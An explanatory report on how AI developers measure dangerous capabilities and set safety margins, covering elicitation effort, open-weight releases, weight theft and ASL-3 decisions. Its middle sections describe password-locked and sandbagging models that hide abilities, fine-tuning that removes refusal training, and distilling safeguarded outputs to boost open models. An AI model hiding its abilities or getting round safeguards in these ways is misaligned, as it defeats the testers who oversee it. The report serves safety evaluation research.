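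The effect of money is easier to extrapolate than that of other resources. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks with $5 per attempt, 25% with $10, 30% with $20 and 35% with $40. Each doubling adds 5 points. An attacker who can afford $640 per attempt has four more doublings, so the estimate for that attacker is 55%. AISI found a roughly constant gain per doubling in its cyber tests, although only over the range it measured. If the gain shrinks at larger budgets, 55% is too high and the margin will be larger than necessary. But the attacker could also pay someone to write a better scaffold, which the estimate does not cover.

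Skill and time are harder to account for. A team could record its best score after each week of work on the scaffold. If the scores were 30%, 38%, 42% and 44%, another month would probably add little. But scores can level off either because the model has reached its limit or because the team has run out of ideas. A second team starting from scratch could help distinguish the two. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers may be able to estimate the gains from their previous assessments when a model is a small improvement on an earlier one, but that a bigger jump in capability may need many more experiments.

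METR's protocol puts measurement and extrapolation on one scale. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 contains tasks of one to four minutes, and each level above covers tasks four times as long, up to 256 hours at level 6. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get a total, L. The model's horizon in hours is then

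H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on all the tasks at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4 and none above that. These success rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If the tester expects a few months of further elicitation to raise success from 50% to 80% at level 3 and from 10% to 40% at level 4, the sum rises by 0.6. This multiplies the horizon by 4^0.6, or about 2.3, to give an adjusted horizon of 3.9 hours, which the tester compares with the threshold.

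If the company has already added the expected gain from larger budgets to the score, the margin should not cover that gain again. It should cover errors in the extrapolation and methods that are still unknown. Sampling error needs its own allowance. When the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, METR lets the tester either treat the model as above the threshold or run all the tasks again. Rerunning a test until the result looks safe will eventually produce a safe result by chance, so METR requires a statistical correction for stopping early.

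All of this costs far more than running a benchmark, and companies now release models often. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI plans to run cheap "Scalable Evaluations" regularly and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. Under its framework, OpenAI uses the deeper tests to validate the cheap ones. This is practical, but a cheap test needs a wider margin. If the last deep dive scored a model 15 points higher than the cheap test did, the company should set the alert threshold for the cheap test at least 15 points lower.

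### How well companies justify their effort

Company policies differ greatly in how much detail they give about how hard their testers try. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

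One criterion is close to the rule of matching the strongest attacker. To score well on it, a framework must justify why the company's elicitation methods get at least as much out of the model as likely attackers could, with details such as how much computing power goes into fine-tuning. A separate criterion covers how the company accounts for post-training enhancements, including those that appear after the test. A company can meet it by stating its safety margin and justifying the size with forecasts based on the pace of earlier enhancements. The last column of the table covers whether outsiders repeat the company's evaluations.

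| Company | Effort matched to attackers | Allowance for enhancements | Tests repeated by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

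OpenAI scored highest on matching attackers because it described several elicitation strategies with nuance and expertise. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but they gave no quantities, so an outsider can't tell whether "fine-tuning" means an afternoon of work or a month.

METR's survey found that seven of the same twelve policies dealt with eliciting a model's full capabilities. These are the seven that scored above zero on matching attackers, so two separate readings of the policies agree. METR also noted that xAI and Magic rely more heavily than most on quantitative benchmarks, and both scored zero for elicitation. Even a precise numerical threshold means little if the company does not say how hard its testers will try to reach it.

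Every company that scored above zero on matching attackers scored lower on allowing for enhancements, where none exceeded 50%. Companies describe known attacks much better than they describe their allowance for unknown ones. Microsoft earned its 50% partly by committing to re-evaluate models at least every six months to assess progress in fine-tuning and tools. This shortens the time a margin has to last but doesn't set its width.

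Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written down, so a company that scored zero may still test its models thoroughly, and one with a high score may not follow its own document. They gave credit more for making a commitment than for its quality, and acknowledged that scoring involves judgement. The scores for Anthropic and OpenAI may also be out of date, since both have been revising their policies.

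### Checking a method against a known answer

Testers normally cannot tell how much ability their methods have missed, but they can measure this in an artificial case by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and seeing how much of it they recover. METR suggests this check in its guidelines, using a password-locked model, which performs at its full level when a prompt contains a secret password and much worse otherwise. The elicitation team tries to recover the full performance without the password.

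The result can be expressed as a recovery rate. Let s₀ be the score without the password, s₁ the score with it, and s the score that the team achieves. The share of the hidden ability that the team recovers is

(s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀).

If a model scores 60% unlocked and 20% locked, and a team's elicitation raises the locked score to 52%, the team has recovered 32 of the 40 lost points, or 80%. The remaining 8 points directly measure the elicitation gap in this artificial case. A company that uses the same methods on a real model would have trouble defending an allowance smaller than 8 points.

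Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless a password was present. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations of the task often fully recovered the hidden ability. It could also recover abilities locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without showing the model any, also often worked but was less reliable.

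The need for demonstrations is a serious limitation. Testers can easily write ten correct solutions to a school maths problem, but they can't demonstrate an attack that no human expert knows how to carry out, which is where a hidden ability would be most worrying.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to recover through circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Prompting could still recover the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it on a programming task. A tester who had checked a prompting method only on multiple-choice questions would have trusted it too much, so the check needs to use tasks that resemble the dangerous one.

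In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared a set of models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. But training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored those models' full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not show that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less for setting a safety margin, because the company needs to know how high the score can go, whether or not the model was underperforming deliberately.

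These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers used a little extra training to hide an ability that the model already displayed, and a little more training can undo this. An ability that a model has never displayed may need a scaffold or workflow that nobody has thought of, and password-locked models cannot reproduce that difficulty. A low recovery rate is therefore strong evidence against an elicitation method, but a high one shows only that the method passes a fairly easy test.

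### The comparison with ciphers

Cryptographers have long measured safety margins from the best known attack. AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, scrambles data by repeating the same basic operation in rounds, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. With a 128-bit key, AES has ten rounds, and the best published attacks that are clearly faster than trying every key get through seven, which leaves a margin of three. One published attack covers all ten rounds, but it is only a few times faster than trying every key. If someone published a clearly faster attack on eight rounds, everyone could see that the margin had shrunk to two.

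Cryptographers apply the same principle as for AI models, starting from the strongest known attack and adding room for better ones. The comparison is less helpful for deciding how much room to add. Every researcher counts rounds in the same way, and a designer who wants a wider margin can add more of them. There is no such unit for the gap between a test score and the ability to cause real harm, and a developer cannot widen that gap for a model it has already trained.

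AES has also had more than two decades of public attack, and the number of rounds that researchers could clearly break has hardly changed, which is good evidence that a margin of three rounds is enough. A developer may have to decide about an AI model when it is only a few weeks old, and the successful attacks may be too dangerous to publish. The attacks on seven rounds of AES also need far more data and computing than anyone could assemble, so even the broken rounds offer some protection in practice. AISI's larger token budgets, by contrast, cost about $10 per run.

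### How much the strongest known attack can show

One objection to starting from the strongest known attack is that the next one may be much stronger. Before the Naptime scaffold, the best known result for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow test was 5%. A tester who matched every existing attacker would have reported that figure, and a margin of 50 points above it would still have been too small. The objection applies even more to state attackers, who may keep better methods secret. In that case, the strongest known attack is weaker than the strongest existing one, and testing with published techniques would not reveal the difference.

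The usual reply is that only a claim about known attacks can be checked now. If a company reports 50% as the best score that current methods can achieve, another team can spend a month trying to beat it. If that team reaches 52%, the company's testers did their job, but if it reaches 65%, they did not, and the company learns this without waiting for new methods. A forecast that elicitation will add no more than 15 points next year can't be checked until the year is over.

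The objection is right about the width of the margin, because a well-matched test leaves less for the margin to cover but doesn't limit what a new method could add. It still makes sense to begin with the strongest known attack, because later gains are impossible to interpret otherwise. If a model's score rises by 15 points in the year after its release, the cause might be a new technique or a weak effort by the original testers. Only a gain from a new technique is evidence of how quickly elicitation improves. A company that tests at full strength every time builds up a record of gains due to new methods alone, and can base its next margin on that record.

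Developers can avoid depending on any particular attack by making the margin so wide that a new one hardly matters. METR offered such a margin in 2024, when it could not yet defend a more exact one. If its protocol gave a model a horizon of less than one hour, METR thought it unlikely that possessing, using or releasing the model, or even training a successor with four times the effective compute, would create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Tasks that METR thought might indicate a concerning level of ability, such as writing a worm that turns a network into a botnet, took people 64 hours or more, far above the one-hour limit. But the best models now have horizons of many hours by METR's later method, so none of them would meet that limit. Their developers have to work with a narrower margin, which makes it much more important to know how hard the testers tried.

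## Margins for models whose weights are released

If elicitation improves faster than expected, a company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it, but one that has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can retest the model and do little about a bad result. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can roll back every downloaded copy or make sure that every copy receives safety updates. An open-weight model's safety margin at release therefore has to cover every elicitation method that people will invent while the model remains useful to an attacker.

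### How long the margin has to last

In the margin formula, B ≥ g × e × u, the growth factor g is 1 for a released model because its developer has finished training it. The elicitation factor e becomes much larger because the developer cannot act on the results of later tests. The table shows how e grows if new methods multiply a model's ability by an assumed 1.2 or 1.4 every three months.

| Time in use after release | e at 1.2 per quarter | e at 1.4 per quarter |
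|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 years | 4.3 | 15 |
| 3 years | 8.9 | 57 |

The figures for later years are probably too high, because new methods often fix the same weaknesses as old ones. But even at the lower rate, three years of use would exhaust a sixfold margin before allowing for measurement error.

Once attackers can download a better open model, the older model's safety margin matters less than the newer one's. In a fast-moving field, that may take only a year. But if developers respond to the growing danger by keeping their new models closed, the last open model remains the best one available to attackers, and its margin has to last longer.

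### Why safeguards cannot replace the margin

Anthropic's 2025 policy let the company deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold if its safeguards were strong enough. This option is mostly unavailable to developers of open-weight models, because anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave out the classifiers, and refusal training is easy to undo. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says that her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from several capable open models.

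Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because it reduces the ability itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call it one of the most durable defences, but warn that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering worked in models of proteins with little damage to their other abilities, but did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. A developer should therefore count filtering towards the margin only if the model still scores low after attempts to retrain it.

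Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. If the capability threshold is a score of 70% and an attacker's fine-tuning could add 15 points, an open model would count as dangerous at 55%. A developer that tests a fine-tuned version has already counted those 15 points and should not subtract them again. Tse and colleagues also want the threshold to reflect the larger number of people who can access an open model, but they do not say how many points to allow for this.

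One classification has four kinds of user, from ordinary people using published jailbreaks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Only a few users can afford to fine-tune the largest models. But one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, so the developer has to plan for the most capable team that might do so.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

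Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one.

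Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with the same software OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. They rewarded the larger version of gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it for biology and for cybersecurity. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold in both areas. In biology, they also included DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three models that anyone could already download.

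For biology, the model learned to use a web browser while answering questions from public, internal and synthetic datasets. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Having many copies of the model vote on each answer did not help.

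For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking challenges and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of five practice networks without hints. No other technique they tried added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

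OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not, even with OpenAI's own training methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, which OpenAI thought unlikely. Wallace and colleagues were slightly more guarded, writing that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability.

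This test was much more demanding than measuring how often the released version refuses, and it closely followed the principle of matching the strongest plausible attacker. But it did not establish how wide the margin was. Wallace and colleagues showed that the fine-tuned model was about as capable as o3 or somewhat less so. OpenAI had judged o3 below High but did not publish how far below. A month earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so the margin there may have been narrow.

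The cybersecurity result is also less reassuring about the long term than about the day of release. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging its time, misusing its tools or giving up too early on a good approach. Better scaffolds can fix some failures of this kind, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that theirs were simple. A score of zero on the practice networks doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding.

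### When other models improve

Attackers can also use newer models to improve an older open one. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked a closed model thousands of harmless chemistry questions. The model had safeguards, but the questions did not trigger them. The researchers used the answers to fine-tune versions of open models that no longer refused requests, then tested the fine-tuned models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons.

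As with password-locked models, the recovery rate is the share of a gap that fine-tuning closes, here the gap between the open model's original score and the closed model's score without its safeguards. Fine-tuned on answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the open model Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap. The smallest open model tested recovered 24.7%. Fine-tuning on chemistry textbooks, or on the open model's own answers, improved the results little or made them worse, so the gain depended on having a stronger model to learn from.

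Kaunismaa and colleagues then replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 4 Opus as the source of the answers. The same Llama model now recovered 71.1% of the gap, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each newer model they tried from Anthropic and from OpenAI produced a larger gain than the one before it.

Suppose the open model scores 20% on a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 60%, and the capability threshold corresponds to 50%. The open model has a margin of 30 points. Recovering 38.8% of the 40-point gap raises its score to about 36% and reduces the margin to 14 points. Recovering 71.1% raises its score to about 48% and reduces the margin to 2 points. The last 12 points disappear because another company released a better model, which the open model's developer could not have included in its tests.

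Safeguards on the closed model helped somewhat. In a separate comparison using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, training on harmful material recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless material. But harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus were more useful for training than harmful ones from the older model. A company that improves both its model and its safeguards could therefore still make other companies' open models more dangerous.

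The percentages are uncertain because an AI model did the grading. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was better, but it lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. A single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure, so recovering 71% of the gap does not mean that an attacker is 71% of the way to a weapon.

The method also doesn't always work. Wallace and colleagues had tried a similar approach in cybersecurity, fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from an early version of o3, and found no improvement. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to solve problems with tools, while Llama may have had more left to learn about chemistry. If so, a model far behind the best closed models may look safe at release but gain the most from later training on their outputs.

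Training on another model's answers is also a normal part of AI development, so it would be hard to prevent. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its model Inkling. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that closed-model companies could vet customers who want advanced scientific help. They also suggest that open-model developers test for such gains before release, allowing for future improvements in closed models. A developer could fine-tune its model on answers from several generations of closed models, measure how quickly the gain grows, and extend the trend over the period the margin has to cover.

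### The argument from marginal risk

Many developers defend an open release by pointing to its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that of existing models and other technologies. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement by January 2025 that the risks of openness should be judged this way. If an attacker can already download an equally dangerous model, keeping a new one closed prevents very little harm and gives up the benefits of openness.

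The argument is sound for a single release if the existing model is as capable as the new one on the dangerous task after equally thorough elicitation. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, so their comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. A developer that compared its own untuned model with a competitor's fine-tuned one could make a dangerous release look harmless.

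The estimated marginal risk of an open release also depends on what it is compared with. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing it with closed models as well as existing tools. But a company can monitor or withdraw a closed model, and attackers may get only limited use from it before they are caught. An equally capable open model would remain available to them without these limits, so its marginal risk could be much higher than one would estimate from the scores. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that it is often difficult to agree on a baseline.

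A more serious problem is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open model scores 50% on a dangerous-capability test, the threshold is at 70%, and developers release a model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open model. After seven releases, the best open model could score 71%. Together the releases would have used up the whole margin, even though each one added little. And if the third developer underestimated its model by 10 points, later developers could use that model's real ability to justify releasing theirs.

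Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem, warning that a series of open releases could push the frontier to the High or Critical level even if none of them was a clear step change. They advised developers to consider absolute risk too. Tse and colleagues propose regularly reviewing whether cumulative progress has changed the threshold for release. An absolute limit solves the problem in the example, because the developer of the seventh model would have to stop at 70% however little that model added.

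Defenders of the marginal approach can fairly reply that a limit no longer protects anyone once a model above it is public. The eighth developer doesn't improve safety by withholding a model that scores 71%, unless attackers could combine it with other models or use it more cheaply than the public ones. The absolute limit is therefore most useful before the first model crosses it, and it works only if every developer able to reach it complies.

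There may not be much time to agree on such a limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open model about six months behind the best closed ones, and Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If the same lag applies to cybersecurity, an open model could match Astra's ability there between March and September 2027. The lag may be longer in cybersecurity than in general ability, but a developer choosing a margin now could not safely assume that.

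A capability threshold can also rise as society's defences improve. If software companies patch the flaws that today's models can find, an open model needs more skill to do the same damage and regains some of its margin. Open models can help with this patching. More than 70 companies argued in a July 2026 letter, described in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In biology, RAND points out that an attacker still has to obtain materials and then make and release the agent. Better screening of DNA orders would make the materials harder to obtain even if models improved. However, model developers don't control most of these defences, which may improve more slowly than elicitation does.

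### What developers did in 2026

In 2026, Thinking Machines tested its two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, under worst-case fine-tuning meant to draw out their most dangerous capabilities. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes this study, along with internal tests and work by four outside organisations. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It called this kind of finding "important but not sufficient" and also considered whether Inkling's image and sound capabilities, or how easily it can be customised, could make harmful abilities easier to use.

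The decision still rested mainly on a comparison with other open models, rather than on a stated distance below a capability threshold. Thinking Machines acknowledged that it had not yet worked out what evidence should justify or stop each step towards full release. Its approach would let a developer release a model with no safety margin if comparable models were already public.

According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI had selected security partners test its model GLM-5.3 first, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to see how much capability outsiders can elicit while it can still withhold the weights, although it does not widen the margin. If scores rose by 10 points during three months of hosted access, the developer would have good reason to expect further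 gains after publishing the weights. But hosted access shows only part of what outsiders could elicit, because the company can restrict how customers fine-tune the model.

Few developers seem to test this carefully. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and found that only one family met all four, while most met none. The computing required may be one reason. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that tests involving fine-tuning need a lot of it, which makes them especially hard to repeat across the thousands of modified models that people share online. A developer might manage a worst-case test of its own model, but it can't test every version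 that others will make.

### Stolen weights

A developer that keeps its weights secret faces much the same problem if someone steals them. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that once weights are published or leaked, the developer cannot shut down the systems others build with them. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and keep improving elicitation for years.

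A theft of weights could be worse than a planned release because companies often keep their most capable models closed. A closed model may already be past a capability threshold and deployed only because of its safeguards, in which case it has no safety margin left and a thief immediately gets a dangerous model. The marginal-risk argument also fails if nothing comparable is publicly available. The company may not know about the theft, whereas a developer that publishes weights knows when the margin starts to shrink.

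However, a stolen model may reach fewer people than a published one, which is available to everyone at once. A state that steals weights may prefer to keep them to itself, and any thief needs enough computing power to run a large model. The developer can't count on either limit, because the thief might sell the weights or put them online.

Anthropic's 2025 policy accounted for the possibility that someone would steal a model and improve it in the months after testing. That period is too short if the thief can keep working on the model for three years. If elicitation improves by a factor of 1.2 per quarter, a hosted model that the developer retests every three months needs an elicitation factor of 1.2, but the same model needs a factor of 8.9 to cover three years of work by someone who steals it soon after a test. Few companies could afford to hold back every model that lacks the wider margin.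 They can reasonably use the narrower one only if theft is very unlikely, so a company's case for its safety margin also depends on how well it protects the weights.

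## What happens when the margin can no longer be shown

A company that wants to release a model without stronger safeguards has to argue that the model is still far enough below the capability threshold. In 2025, Anthropic and then OpenAI could no longer make this argument for their best models, although they could not show that the models were dangerous either. Both applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Companies have since faced similar decisions in cybersecurity and at higher thresholds.

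### The argument from inability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries already use them, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to AI. The simplest argument it describes, inability, is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

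To make this argument, a red team (people who play the part of attackers) lists the ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Testing directly whether a model can develop a biological weapon would be dangerous, so the team designs safer proxy tasks, such as answering basic questions about the subject. The developer then has to defend five claims:

1. A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the dangerous plans.
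2. The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do the tasks.
4. The model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
5. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous plans, compared with real attackers and with the model itself.

The safety margin mainly supports the last two claims. A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for a task, so the developer must either show that the model would stay below the threshold even with a better one, or track progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if better scaffolds make it dangerous. The second option works only if nobody has stolen the weights.

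Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task, or with its separate parts. Suppose a developer has four hacking tasks of increasing difficulty, ending with an autonomous attack on a real target. If the model can do only the first two, the margin is the difference in difficulty between the second task and the real attack. The margin is wide if the model fails even the easiest task, and much narrower if it can do the third.

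Clymer and colleagues think an inability argument can be very strong for a weak model. GPT-2, from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever scaffold someone builds for it. But they rate the argument as weak for very capable models, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. They expect developers to move on to control arguments, in which developers accept that a model may be dangerous and claim that safeguards prevent the harm.

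### Anthropic's four requirements and its default

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy turned the inability argument into a procedure. To keep a model under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, Anthropic had to meet four requirements:

- **Threat models.** Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most serious combinations of attacker, method and harm, and argue convincingly that it had not left out any substantial risk.
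- **Evaluations.** The tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to explain the results and check that a badly designed test had not caused them.
- **Elicitation.** Researchers standing in for realistic attackers had to be unable to get sufficiently useful results from the model, even without its safety training.
- **Forecasting.** Anthropic had to estimate informally how likely further training and elicitation were to improve the results before the next full assessment.

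The forecast is the weakest of the four, although it bears most directly on how long the margin will last. Anthropic said it aimed to improve its forecasts until it could rely on them for judgements about risk, which implies that it could not yet do so.

If Anthropic could not meet the requirements, it had to treat the model as having passed the threshold, which meant applying the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 ones. This puts the burden of proof on the company, because a model gets the stronger safeguards when the evidence is too weak to tell whether it is above or below the threshold. Anthropic expected that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a substantial period, even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

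The default was practical only if the stronger safeguards were ready. If they were not, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or switching to a less capable model for certain subjects. Otherwise it would have to withdraw the model from use, and if it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. Anthropic thought these stronger restrictions would rarely be necessary. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough, so the people applying the default also bore its commercial cost.

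### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 alongside a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic distinguished tests that can rule out a dangerous ability from tests that can confirm it. Confirming it is much harder and usually requires a trial with human participants.

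Anthropic ran one such trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan, some using only basic internet resources and others also using a version of Claude without safeguards. Consultants from Deloitte graded the plans. The table compares the results of this trial and three other tests with the limits Anthropic had set.

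| Test | Anthropic's limits | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the group without Claude | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Ruled out below 50%, confirmed above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Ruled out below 50%, confirmed above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
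| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above the limit | Above the limit |
| Safeguards applied | | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |

In the planning trial, Opus 4 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered its ratio of 2.53 too close to the limit to rule out danger. The groups were small, which supports that caution. People with Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those without it scored 25%, each with a stated uncertainty of 13 points. At the extremes of those ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12).

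The upper limit of 5 times was also flawed. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out that with the comparison group at 25%, a fivefold improvement would have required a score of 125%. Even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic did not depend entirely on the ratio, because it had a separate limit for raw uplift.

Other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers said the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before.

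Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 still required considerable judgement, even with numerical limits. The model scored above 50% on both virology tasks, so neither result ruled out the dangerous ability. Anthropic kept it at ASL-2 because it did much worse than Opus 4 overall and the specialists found no significant increase in risk. The planning trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, although Anthropic did not expect further testing to change its decision.

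The ASL-3 safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous biological content in real time, monitoring afterwards, and rewards for people who report ways around these defences. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, it limited how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow a thief because the weight files are so large.

Anthropic had prepared these measures in advance. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need them, but its progress suggested that a later model soon might. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not reached the threshold.

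Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards. It judged the model well below that level because, even with extensive elicitation using specialised tools, it performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several harder biology tasks. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 and had not publicly done so. The policy did describe the next capability threshold for these weapons, so Anthropic could still measure the distance to it. But Anthropic had not specified the safeguards a model would need at that threshold, so it would have been less prepared if the margin below it had also disappeared.

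### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step research. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates it High for biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for a High rating.

OpenAI's main reason was that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, so a series of minor gains could take a later one past the threshold. Acting on the total of these gains avoids the problem that developers of open models face when they consider only marginal risk.

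The test results were not clear evidence of danger. ChatGPT agent was the best of OpenAI's models at correcting laboratory protocols but scored below the median expert's 42%. It correctly answered four of ten advanced biology questions that required searching the literature, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside specialists who used a helpful-only version thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience. They also thought beginners would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set back even someone with some experience by months.

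Partway through SecureBio's tests, the agent apparently changed and began answering after a single short step instead of a long series of searches. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. Low scores from a malfunctioning agent provide little evidence about the distance to a threshold.

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* found that the agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. This raises doubts about how far below the High threshold those earlier models were. One of them, o3, was the baseline in the worst-case test of gpt-oss.

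OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and checked all of its traffic in two stages. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether each response was safe to show. OpenAI also banned users who tried to create a biological threat. However, the *ChatGPT Agent* review notes that the company did not say whether it had put in place the security controls that a High rating requires.

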